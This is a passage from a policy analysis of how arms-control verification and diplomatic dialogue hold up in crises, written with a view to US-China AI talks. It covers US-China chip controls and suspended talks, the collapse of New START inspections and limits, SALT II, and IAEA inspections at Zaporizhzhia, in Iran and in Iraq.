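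Neither government announced an end to the talks, but the next AI round did not take place until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva and after a change of president in Washington. That gap was longer than any in the table, even though China had cancelled the channels listed there outright. Counting formal suspensions therefore understates how easily dialogue can stop. A young forum without a schedule or permanent staff can disappear because officials don't arrange the next meeting.

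Biden and Xi reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, four months after China had stopped the arms control consultations. So leaders can agree on a red line while their officials are not negotiating. The lack of talks mattered more afterwards, because officials had no dedicated forum for working out what human control required, such as whether AI may analyse the warning data a president would use in deciding to launch.

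### Chip controls and the January deadline

The current friction is more about chips and tariffs than Taiwan. The US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for some American companies. It also covers chips for overseas data centres that sell significant computing capacity to firms based in China. Existing data centres have 90 days after the rule took effect to get approval, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of other outlets' reports, gives the effective date as 19 November, which would put the deadline at about 17 February 2027.

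This could badly hurt China's AI industry. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The article also describes a tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep supplying critical minerals to American buyers.

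China's past behaviour suggests that it would answer chip controls with economic measures before it cut off talks. The United States introduced major chip rules in October 2022 and expanded them in October 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Xi and Biden met within weeks each time, first at Bali and then at Woodside. At Woodside Xi complained that export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", but he still restored the military channels. When the Biden administration widened its chip curbs again in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

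Lin Jian's July 2024 press conference allows an unusually direct comparison of China's responses to three American provocations. He condemned efforts to restrict chip sales to China and promised visa restrictions in return for American ones, but he announced a halt to talks only over the arms sales to Taiwan.

Beijing has so far reacted to the new rule in much the same way. On 17 November the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked Washington to return to consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later China extended its pause on the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. The pause would otherwise have ended on 27 November, the day planned for the next round of AI talks, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

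On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. The next day China's commerce ministry again asked for dialogue but reserved the right to respond, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, told Voice of America that China had extended the suspension of its minerals export ban by only two months, which roughly matches the expiry of the tariff deal on 10 January.

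There is still good reason to expect chip controls to cause trouble for the AI dialogue, because chips are much closer to its subject than they were to climate policy or drug enforcement. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and his department, the Treasury, also directed and wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Washington kept chip controls out of its September proposal for AI alerts, but Beijing could make access to chips a condition for further talks, as it did with Taiwan when it suspended arms control talks in 2024. Kulacki counts technology restrictions among the grievances behind that suspension.

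China did not include trade among the dialogues it suspended over Taiwan in August 2022, so holding the AI dialogue within the trade consultations might protect it in a dispute over Taiwan. However, this arrangement also puts the AI dialogue at risk if the truce collapses in January.

Beijing seems unlikely to formally suspend dialogue over the chip rule alone before the truce expires, because the Miami summit is close and the minerals ban gives it a more powerful way to retaliate. Postponing a round of AI talks would be easier, and the experience after Geneva suggests that a postponement could last for years. A large arms sale to Taiwan or another visit like Pelosi's is more likely to cause an outright suspension. Congress could also provoke one with a bill, introduced in April 2026, that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit cited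 the bill in warning that Beijing's patience has limits.

### A rupture without a war

All these cases were crises short of war. The only thing either military shot down was an unmanned balloon, and the presidents remained willing to meet. The restoration times in the table therefore show how long dialogue takes to recover when both leaders want it back and neither country has suffered casualties. In a war over Taiwan, a summit could be politically impossible until the fighting ended. Officers might also avoid maritime safety talks for fear of helping the enemy find their ships and aircraft. But accidental escalation would be far more dangerous, which might persuade both governments to keep one emergency line open while they cancelled everything else. China's choices between 2022 and 2024 don't show which of these pressures would be stronger.

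## Nuclear arms control during Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the United States was soon arming Ukraine. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had four years left to run and gave the United States the right to inspect Russian nuclear bases. American and Russian forces never fought each other, so this rupture too fell short of great-power war. But American weapons were killing Russian soldiers, which had no parallel in the disputes over Taiwan. New START also had binding limits and a detailed verification system, which the US-China dialogues lacked. The treaty's parts stopped working one after another over almost six years.

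### What the treaty limited

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, then the American and Russian presidents, signed New START in April 2010. From February 2018 each country could have no more than:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, including those not in use

Every warhead on a deployed missile counted towards New START's limit of 1,550. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20. The treaty used this rule because neither side normally keeps its bombers loaded, so inspectors would have found no warheads to count. The limit of 800 launchers and bombers stopped either country from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers it could quickly fill, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons.

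### How each side checked the other

Twice a year each government declared its totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. It also notified the other when a weapon changed location or status. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it. The two sides could also exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, for up to five launches each a year.

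Inspectors checked the declarations with up to 18 short-notice visits a year, ten to active bases and eight to sites that held only non-deployed weapons. At active bases, the hosts first had to state how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the number had to be visible.

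With ten counts a year, inspectors could not catch every violation. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 20 of its 500 missiles, and inspectors picked ten missiles at random. The chance of finding at least one of the 20 would be 1 − (1 − 20/500)¹⁰, or about 34%. If inspectors did this every year, the chance would rise to about 71% over three years.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint US-Russian body, handled disputes about the New START treaty. It had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise.

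### Inspections went first, then data

Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, and the commission last met in October 2021, according to the news report *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty*. The two countries still cooperated during the pause, extending the treaty for five years in February 2021.

In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume. Its foreign ministry argued that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept Russian inspectors from making the same trips to the United States. Moscow then postponed a commission meeting planned for November. Washington formally found that Russia was breaking the treaty in January 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group.

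President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Center regards this as confirming existing Russian policy. That is true of the inspections, but Russia had still been sending data and notifications. It stopped on 28 February, the day it formally notified Washington of the suspension, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

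The United States responded with what it called lawful countermeasures, steps that would normally breach an agreement but that international law permits in response to the other side's violation. It withheld its own data update for March 2023 and stopped sending notifications on 1 June. Russia had started the breakdown, but by summer neither government was sending the other the information the treaty required.

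| Part of the system | What the other side gained from it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | A warhead count on a missile of its choice | Both sides paused them in March 2020; Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 |
| Consultative commission | A place to raise complaints | Last met in October 2021 |
| Data declarations | Totals, and warheads at each base | Russia stopped in February 2023; the US withheld its March 2023 update |
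| Treaty notifications | News of movements and changes in status | Russia stopped in February 2023, the US in June 2023 |
| Telemetry | Data from missile tests | No exchange for launches made in 2023 |
| Numerical limits | Some confidence about the size of the rival force | Both sides said they kept them until February 2026 |
| Launch notifications | Warning that a missile launch is a test | Continued under a separate agreement |

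The launch notifications continued because they did not depend on New START. When Russia suspended the treaty, its foreign ministry promised to keep exchanging them, according to a 2026 report by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Georgian service. The two countries also kept their nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed round the clock to pass on such messages. Washington and Moscow were still applying a range of Cold War risk-reduction measures after New START expired, according to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*.

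The parts of nuclear arms control that needed the most access failed first. Inspections bring a rival's officers onto nuclear bases, and data declarations reveal what is there. Numerical limits require only restraint, which also saves money. Launch notifications protect the country that sends them, because a rival that mistakes a test for an attack might fire back.

### Moscow's reasons and Washington's reply

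According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, Putin blamed the West's attempts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine and objected that the treaty ignored British and French nuclear weapons. He also complained that Western governments wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine was attacking with their help. This complaint is harder to dismiss than the others, and it resembles Germany's complaint about the Danube commission in 1940.

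Russia also had grievances unrelated to Ukraine. The United States had converted some weapons so that they could no longer carry nuclear arms, and had stopped counting them in its totals. Moscow rejected many of these conversions, including those of 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers, and calculated that the United States was 101 over the limit, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026). *Russia, US No Longer Bound by Nuclear Arms Reduction Treaty* (Olugbode, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry also claimed that US missile defences had upset the balance on which the treaty rested and amounted to a material breach. Such a breach would have entitled Russia to suspend the treaty.

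Russia's complaint about missile defence is legally weak. Russia had signed a preamble stating that existing defences did not undermine either side's nuclear forces, and the treaty did not restrict American plans for more. The dispute over conversions was a real disagreement about compliance, but Russia was refusing to attend the commission set up to settle such questions.

The United States told Russia on 14 March 2023 that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia remained bound by the treaty. It also proposed an emergency meeting of the commission, which Russia promptly rejected. New START did let either country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Russia never used this clause. Withdrawing would have ended the limits on American forces as well.

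### What the United States could still judge

By the end of 2024 American inspectors had not made a treaty visit to a Russian base for more than four years, and Washington had received no Russian data for almost two. The State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above any of the treaty's limits that year, but it could not say whether Russia had kept to the limit of 1,550 warheads. It thought Russia had probably been close to that number for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times.

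Satellites can find silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, judged that each side could probably check the limits of 700 and 800 with its own satellites and sensors but would find the warhead limit much harder to check.

In March 2022 Russia declared 526 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,474 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. That put it 174 below the treaty's limit on missiles and bombers but only 76 below its limit on warheads. An estimate that was wrong by 100 would not have mattered much for the first limit but could have hidden a violation of the second.

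The State Department conceded that even full compliance with the inspection rules would not have removed all doubt about exactly how many warheads Russia had. It also declined to conclude that Russia's violations threatened American national security. A few dozen extra warheads would have had little effect on the balance between forces of this size.

Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, is much less forgiving and calls New START a failed agreement. She argues that Washington should have aimed its responses at defeating Russia in Ukraine rather than prioritizing the treaty's survival. Her view gains some support from Russia's behaviour in December 2024, when it repeated its promise to respect the limits but refused to discuss American doubts. Still, the treaty's record gave American analysts a baseline for their estimates, and neither government started a rapid build-up while the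 treaty remained in force.

Since the treaty expired, outsiders have had less information. The US Senate had required annual reports on Russian compliance and an annual certification that American satellites were good enough to monitor it. Those requirements ended with the treaty, and the NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington, wants Congress to include similar ones in new legislation.

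### The offer to keep the limits

The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had already used. On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include a return to inspections or data exchanges, so Washington could only have partly checked Russia's compliance.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), President Donald Trump had reportedly shown interest in keeping New START's limits in July 2025, but he never formally answered Putin. "If it expires, it expires," he said in January 2026, promising a better agreement, as quoted in Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that arms control had to include China because its arsenal was growing fast. He also said that Russia had violated New START for years and that the United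 States should not be the only country bound by it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign ministry had declared the day before that neither country was bound by "any obligations or symmetrical declarations", according to the National Herald's *Russia says New START obligations no longer apply* (2026). A week later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Moscow would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. Some analysts thought Russia wanted to avoid paying for an arms race on top of the war, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026). If they were right, Russia's restraint is weak evidence of how well a treaty can hold back a state that wants to expand its arsenal.

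Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an arms control podcast, mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said on 17 February that he knew of no such arrangement and that the limits no longer bound the United States, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. When the six months ended in August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington was refusing dialogue under current conditions.

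Russia and the United States could each add hundreds of warheads within a couple of years, according to experts cited in Geo News' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. They could do much of this by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles, which is hard to detect by satellite.

### The Cold War comparison

The United States and the Soviet Union had kept to an arms control agreement during an earlier breakdown in relations. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which limited each side's missile launchers and bombers, in June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. The Senate never approved it.

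Both governments nevertheless largely observed SALT II for years. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it, said in 1982 that he would not undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 his administration took a missile submarine out of service to stay under one of the treaty's limits. He also accused Moscow of violations, including testing a new type of missile that the treaty banned. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer follow the treaty, and American forces exceeded one of its limits that November.

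SALT II needed no inspectors. The parties counted launchers by satellite, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and treated every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. In 1980, both sides could check compliance even if a crisis ruined their relations. New START replaced the assumption about warheads with actual numbers, which were more accurate but depended on access that Russia could withdraw.

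The talks were more fragile. In November 1983, as the United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Western Europe, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on those weapons. In December they refused to set a date for resuming the separate talks on long-range weapons. New negotiations covering both began in Geneva in March 1985 and led to a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987 and the first START treaty in 1991.

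The United States armed Afghan fighters throughout those negotiations, and the last Soviet troops did not leave Afghanistan until 1989. So arming a rival's enemy does not by itself make arms control impossible. The war in Ukraine was a harder case because it was much larger, was on Russia's border, and included attacks on the bases of the nuclear bombers that New START covered.

### The Shenzhen declaration

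Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping jointly addressed nuclear weapons for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their declaration, published in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no limits, provides for no inspections or data exchanges, and gives no date for a first meeting. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

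This text is weaker than a statement that China, Russia and the United States signed with Britain and France in January 2022. The earlier statement used the same sentence about nuclear war and also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. Daryl Kimball makes this comparison in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He adds that the five countries have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after signing the 2022 statement.

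China remains the main obstacle to three-way limits. It has more than 600 warheads by most estimates, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it wants both to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports, however, that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among the three countries. ECFR suggests starting with a three-way agreement to announce missile launches in advance, the kind of measure that survived between Washington and Moscow. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily warned the United States before two missile tests in the Pacific.

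### War or older disputes?

Russia had complained about missile defence and converted launchers before the invasion, yet it still extended New START in 2021. The invasion and the Western response to it therefore best explain why verification never resumed. The pandemic made it easier for Russia to refuse inspections, because inspectors had already been gone for more than two years and Russia did not have to expel them. An AI agreement with inspections could be just as vulnerable after a pause that both sides had accepted for innocent reasons.

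New START's limits ended for different reasons than its inspections. The treaty would have expired in February 2026 even if inspections had continued, and replacing it required negotiation. In 2020, the first Trump administration tried to include China in a new agreement, which China refused, and to limit Russia's shorter-range weapons. The United States made the same demands again in 2026. Russia offered to keep the limits during the war, which suggests that the war had not made all restraint impossible.

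The war still made a successor treaty less likely. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion, so officials lost the forum where they might have prepared one. The collapse of inspections also made Putin's offer less valuable to the United States and gave Rubio a reason to dismiss the old treaty. Without the war, the two countries would probably have restored inspections and might have agreed to keep the limits informally while they negotiated, but the disagreement over China would have remained.

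## Nuclear inspectors in war zones: Ukraine and Iran

The New START inspectors who visited Russia worked for the US government, so Russia could treat every visit as a concession to an enemy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, answers to a board of 35 countries. Since 2022 it has kept staff at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian troops occupy, but its inspectors have not entered any of the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

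### How safeguards work

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise not to acquire them, and each signs an agreement that lets the IAEA check. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to show that nobody has moved nuclear material out of peaceful use.

The state first declares its nuclear material in accounting reports to the agency and provides design information about each facility. Inspectors then visit to weigh and sample the material and to compare the buildings with the plans. Because they can't be everywhere, they put seals on containers and leave cameras in storage areas. A seal doesn't keep anyone out, but opening it leaves a trace. If the seals are intact and the recordings are complete, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. Specialists call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

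Inspectors check that the opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals the closing stock, apart from small measurement errors. During a gap in monitoring, they have only the state's word for what came in and went out.

When inspectors return, they can measure the nuclear material on site, but they can't tell from a shortfall where the rest went. At a bombed plant, it may have leaked out or be under rubble, or someone may have taken it to make a weapon. Even if nothing is missing, the state could have produced more material at a place nobody was watching. Inspectors have to reconstruct what happened while they were away from operating logs that the state kept.

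### Zaporizhzhia: inspectors on the front line

Russian forces have controlled the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power plant in Europe, since March 2022. The IAEA's first team arrived on 1 September 2022, and the group that replaced it included experts in safety, security and safeguards, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The reactors no longer generate electricity, but their fuel still needs cooling, so the plant could have a serious accident.

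Getting staff in and out is dangerous. The usual route started in Ukrainian territory and crossed the front line a few kilometres from the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi*. In December 2024 a drone attack caught IAEA experts during a rotation. In February 2025 the agency called off another rotation because of heavy fighting, even though both sides had promised in writing that it would be safe, as the IAEA's *Update 274* (2025) describes.

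Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, then sent the next team through Russia, which raised the worry that the agency was treating the occupation as legitimate. Grossi said the route was an exception made only to protect his staff, and the agency said it had discussed the change with Ukraine's president and foreign minister, according to LB.ua (2025).

The rotations have continued, though less often. The IAEA sent its first 19 teams over a little more than 20 months, or nearly one a month. Since the 19th team, the average interval has been about seven weeks, and the 37th team, of four people, arrived on 20 November 2026. TASS's *Regular rotation of IAEA inspectors takes place at Zaporozhye NPP* reports that Russian soldiers, national guardsmen and police provided security.

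International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) experts at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant can walk around much of the site, talk to workers, check radiation levels and report explosions they hear. But in 2023 and 2024 the agency repeatedly reported that the plant's Russian management had kept its team out of parts of the turbine halls.

The agency also doesn't say who is attacking the plant. According to the Iranian newspaper Javan, Grossi explained in November 2026 that his staff are not political analysts and must be able to verify independently what they say. A spokeswoman for the Russian-run plant had said in October that 12 workers had died in attacks since April. Grossi condemned the killings without naming anyone. Not assigning blame probably helps keep the mission in place, because the agency would still need the permission of any army it blamed for the next rotation.

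Both governments benefit from the arrangement. Ukraine gets outside witnesses at a plant it can't reach, and the agency still describes the plant as Ukrainian. Russia gets an international audience when it blames Ukraine for attacks, and the visits give its management of the plant some legitimacy. TASS calls the plant a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Neither country wants a radioactive release close to its own people and troops. The agency has also negotiated local truces so that power lines can be repaired.

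Hosting the team poses little military risk to either army, because the plant's location is already well known and four safety experts learn very little there that would help an enemy choose targets. Ukraine also accepts IAEA missions at plants it controls, and by January 2026 it was hosting the 52nd at its South Ukraine plant, according to Energoatom's *The IAEA monitoring mission rotated at the SUNPP* (2026).

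However, the mission provides only an independent account of the plant's condition. The agency has published principles for protecting nuclear plants in wartime, but it cannot enforce them, and the spokeswoman called the attacks of 2026 unprecedented in scale.

### Iran: how the inspectors lost access

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards duties. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 2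 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors soon regained some access. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspections in Cairo on 9 September, and by November inspectors had checked many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). They had still not entered the bombed ones. On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding fuller reporting, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. That left the agency without an agreed procedure for returning to the bombed facilities, but it continued its other checks in Iran until the next attack, three months later.

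The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the International Atomic Energy Agency stopped its inspections there for a second time. In March, satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but the plant itself was intact. The agency resumed inspections at Bushehr in early June and has inspected no other Iranian site since the war began.

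Bushehr is probably the easiest site for Iran to open to inspectors. It burns Russian uranium enriched to 4.5% uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. A bomb normally needs about 90%, so inspectors at Bushehr learn little about whether Iran could make a bomb.

In June 2026, President Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that could have restored wider access. Under it, Iran would deal with its enriched uranium as part of a final agreement, partly by diluting it under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead three weeks later, according to the text of the agency's November report posted on the Iranian news site Tabnak. The agency then asked to inspect a research reactor in Tehran and a set of laboratories that the 2025 strikes had not damaged, but Iran did not let it in.

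### What the agency no longer knows

The IAEA's last estimate, from 13 June 2025, put Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this most sensitive stock, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from information such as the plants' operating records.

The 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick if Iran enriched it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The agency assumes that about 25 kg of uranium-235 could make one bomb. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, so a missing tenth could be enough for a weapon. After an attack, inspectors might struggle to account for the last tenth even if Iran helped them. The material is uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated, and nobody outside Iran knows how many of its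 containers survived.

In June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that most of the stock was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. But in February the agency had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels there in satellite images, which cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

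The agency knows even less about Iran's fourth enrichment plant, also at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when Israel attacked Iran (Libnanews, 2026). Iran has still not said exactly where the plant is. In November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

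The IAEA therefore says it lacks the evidence to conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, but it has not found that Iran is building a bomb. On 9 September 2026 its board nevertheless referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the Council met on 27 October, but that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

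### Who caused the gap?

Iran blames the attackers. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, called the loss of continuity of knowledge a direct consequence of an unlawful war. He pointed out that the agency had itself stopped inspecting because Iran was unsafe, and asked how Iran could now guarantee access under the threat of more attacks. He also claimed that Iran had not suspended its duties but was unable to perform them.

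This is largely right about the uranium, which inspectors were monitoring closely until the day Israel attacked, but wrong about other parts of the programme. Since February 2021, the agency has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities in the same month. Najafi's claim that Iran never suspended its duties is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

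Najafi based his legal case on articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 lets a state withdraw from a treaty when something indispensable to carrying it out has been permanently lost or destroyed, but only suspend it when the obstacle is temporary. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The convention applies only to treaties between states, and Iran's agreement is with an international organisation, but the same principles probably apply under customary law.

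Even if bombing makes a collapsed hall impossible to inspect, Iran can still report what it knows about the hall's contents, and its safeguards agreement requires it to do so without delay. The legal argument also doesn't explain why Iran closed its undamaged facilities to inspectors, who had visited some of them in the autumn of 2025.

Grossi replies that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board on 19 November 2026 that no current technical reason prevented inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Their case is weaker because the United States was one of the attackers. The three European governments had told the board in March that they took no part in the strikes, according to the UK government's *Implementation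 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026).

### Do inspections help attackers choose targets?

Iran also argues that inspections endanger its facilities. It told IAEA members on 18 November 2026 that information from inspections could reach the United States, which sits on the board, and help it plan attacks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Washington made this fear more plausible by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran said the offer might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

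The timing of the attacks also looks bad for the agency. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and in June 2025 it came one day later. But Israel could not have planned a campaign of that size overnight, and the attackers didn't need inspectors to find the main sites. An Iranian exile group exposed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, and Western leaders revealed the one at Fordow in 2009. Inspectors could still have provided useful details, such as which halls were in use or where the uranium was. There is no public evidence that such details reached the attackers, although outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence even if it existed.

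Secrecy has not clearly protected Iran either. Iran says the attacks also targeted the Isfahan enrichment plant, which no inspector has ever seen. In February 2026 the agency offered to review the plant's design in an office in Tehran instead of at the site. Iran didn't accept, which suggests that the inspectors' safety was not its only concern. It may have wanted to keep the plant's location or contents secret from the United States and Israel.

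Grossi has suggested revising the Cairo agreement and having inspectors return gradually. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran says it is committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allow, but that the "root causes" must be addressed first. So the agency sees access as a way to build trust, but Iran wants the threat of attack to end before it grants access.

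### Iraq: inspections on the victors' terms

In 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and made the lifting of sanctions depend on this. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere at short notice, which ordinary safeguards did not allow.

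Inspectors soon discovered that while the IAEA had been regularly checking Iraq's declared reactor fuel, Iraq had been running a secret bomb programme elsewhere. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had also planned to take highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel for a weapon. The coalition's bombing interrupted that work.

When inspectors returned in May 1991, they accounted for the fuel. This was easier than it would be in Iran, because the fuel came in solid pieces that inspectors could count, the interruption had lasted only months, and a defeated government had to let them in.

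Iraq still resisted, and in June 1991 its guards fired warning shots while inspectors were photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. But the inspectors stayed for years, destroyed much of what they found, and installed cameras at industrial sites. By 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce significant amounts of material for nuclear weapons. UNSCOM had more unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons.

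Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in the autumn of 1998, complaining that sanctions had not ended and that the commission was spying for Washington. It briefly backed down, but in December UNSCOM's head reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams. The inspectors left on 16 December, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing the same day. Weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, and until then Western governments had to estimate Iraq's weapons without them.

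Iraq's spying complaint had some basis. In January 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. It is less certain whether the results helped to select targets for the December bombing. The episode is still the best evidence for Iran's fear, but UNSCOM relied heavily on staff and equipment lent by governments.

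The IAEA had already resumed yearly visits in January 2000, under Iraq's ordinary NPT agreement, to check the nuclear material the country still held. Like Iran at Bushehr, Iraq accepted narrow checks on material of little military value while refusing wider ones.

### What the three cases have in common

| | Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Iran, since June 2025 | Iraq, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted inspectors there | Ukraine, the IAEA and, on its own terms, Russia | The IAEA and Western governments | The Security Council, above all the United States and Britain |
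| Who attacked | Russia seized the plant; each side blames the other for later attacks on it | Israel and the United States | The US-led coalition in 1991; the United States and Britain in 1998 |
| What the inspected side gained | Ukraine: witnesses and continued recognition. Russia: an audience and some standing | Very little, apart from keeping normal relations at Bushehr | A promise of sanctions relief that it did not receive in those years |
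| What happened to access | Continued, with longer intervals | Shrank to one plant | Ended when the inspectors left before the bombing |

Inspectors kept their access where the side that controlled the site benefited from granting it. Iran and Iraq were supposed to benefit later, through a diplomatic settlement or an end to sanctions, but both came to doubt that they would. In both countries, an attacker also helped direct the inspections or received their results. Russia has military control of the Zaporizhzhia plant, so it doesn't have to worry about what a few foreign inspectors might tell Ukraine.

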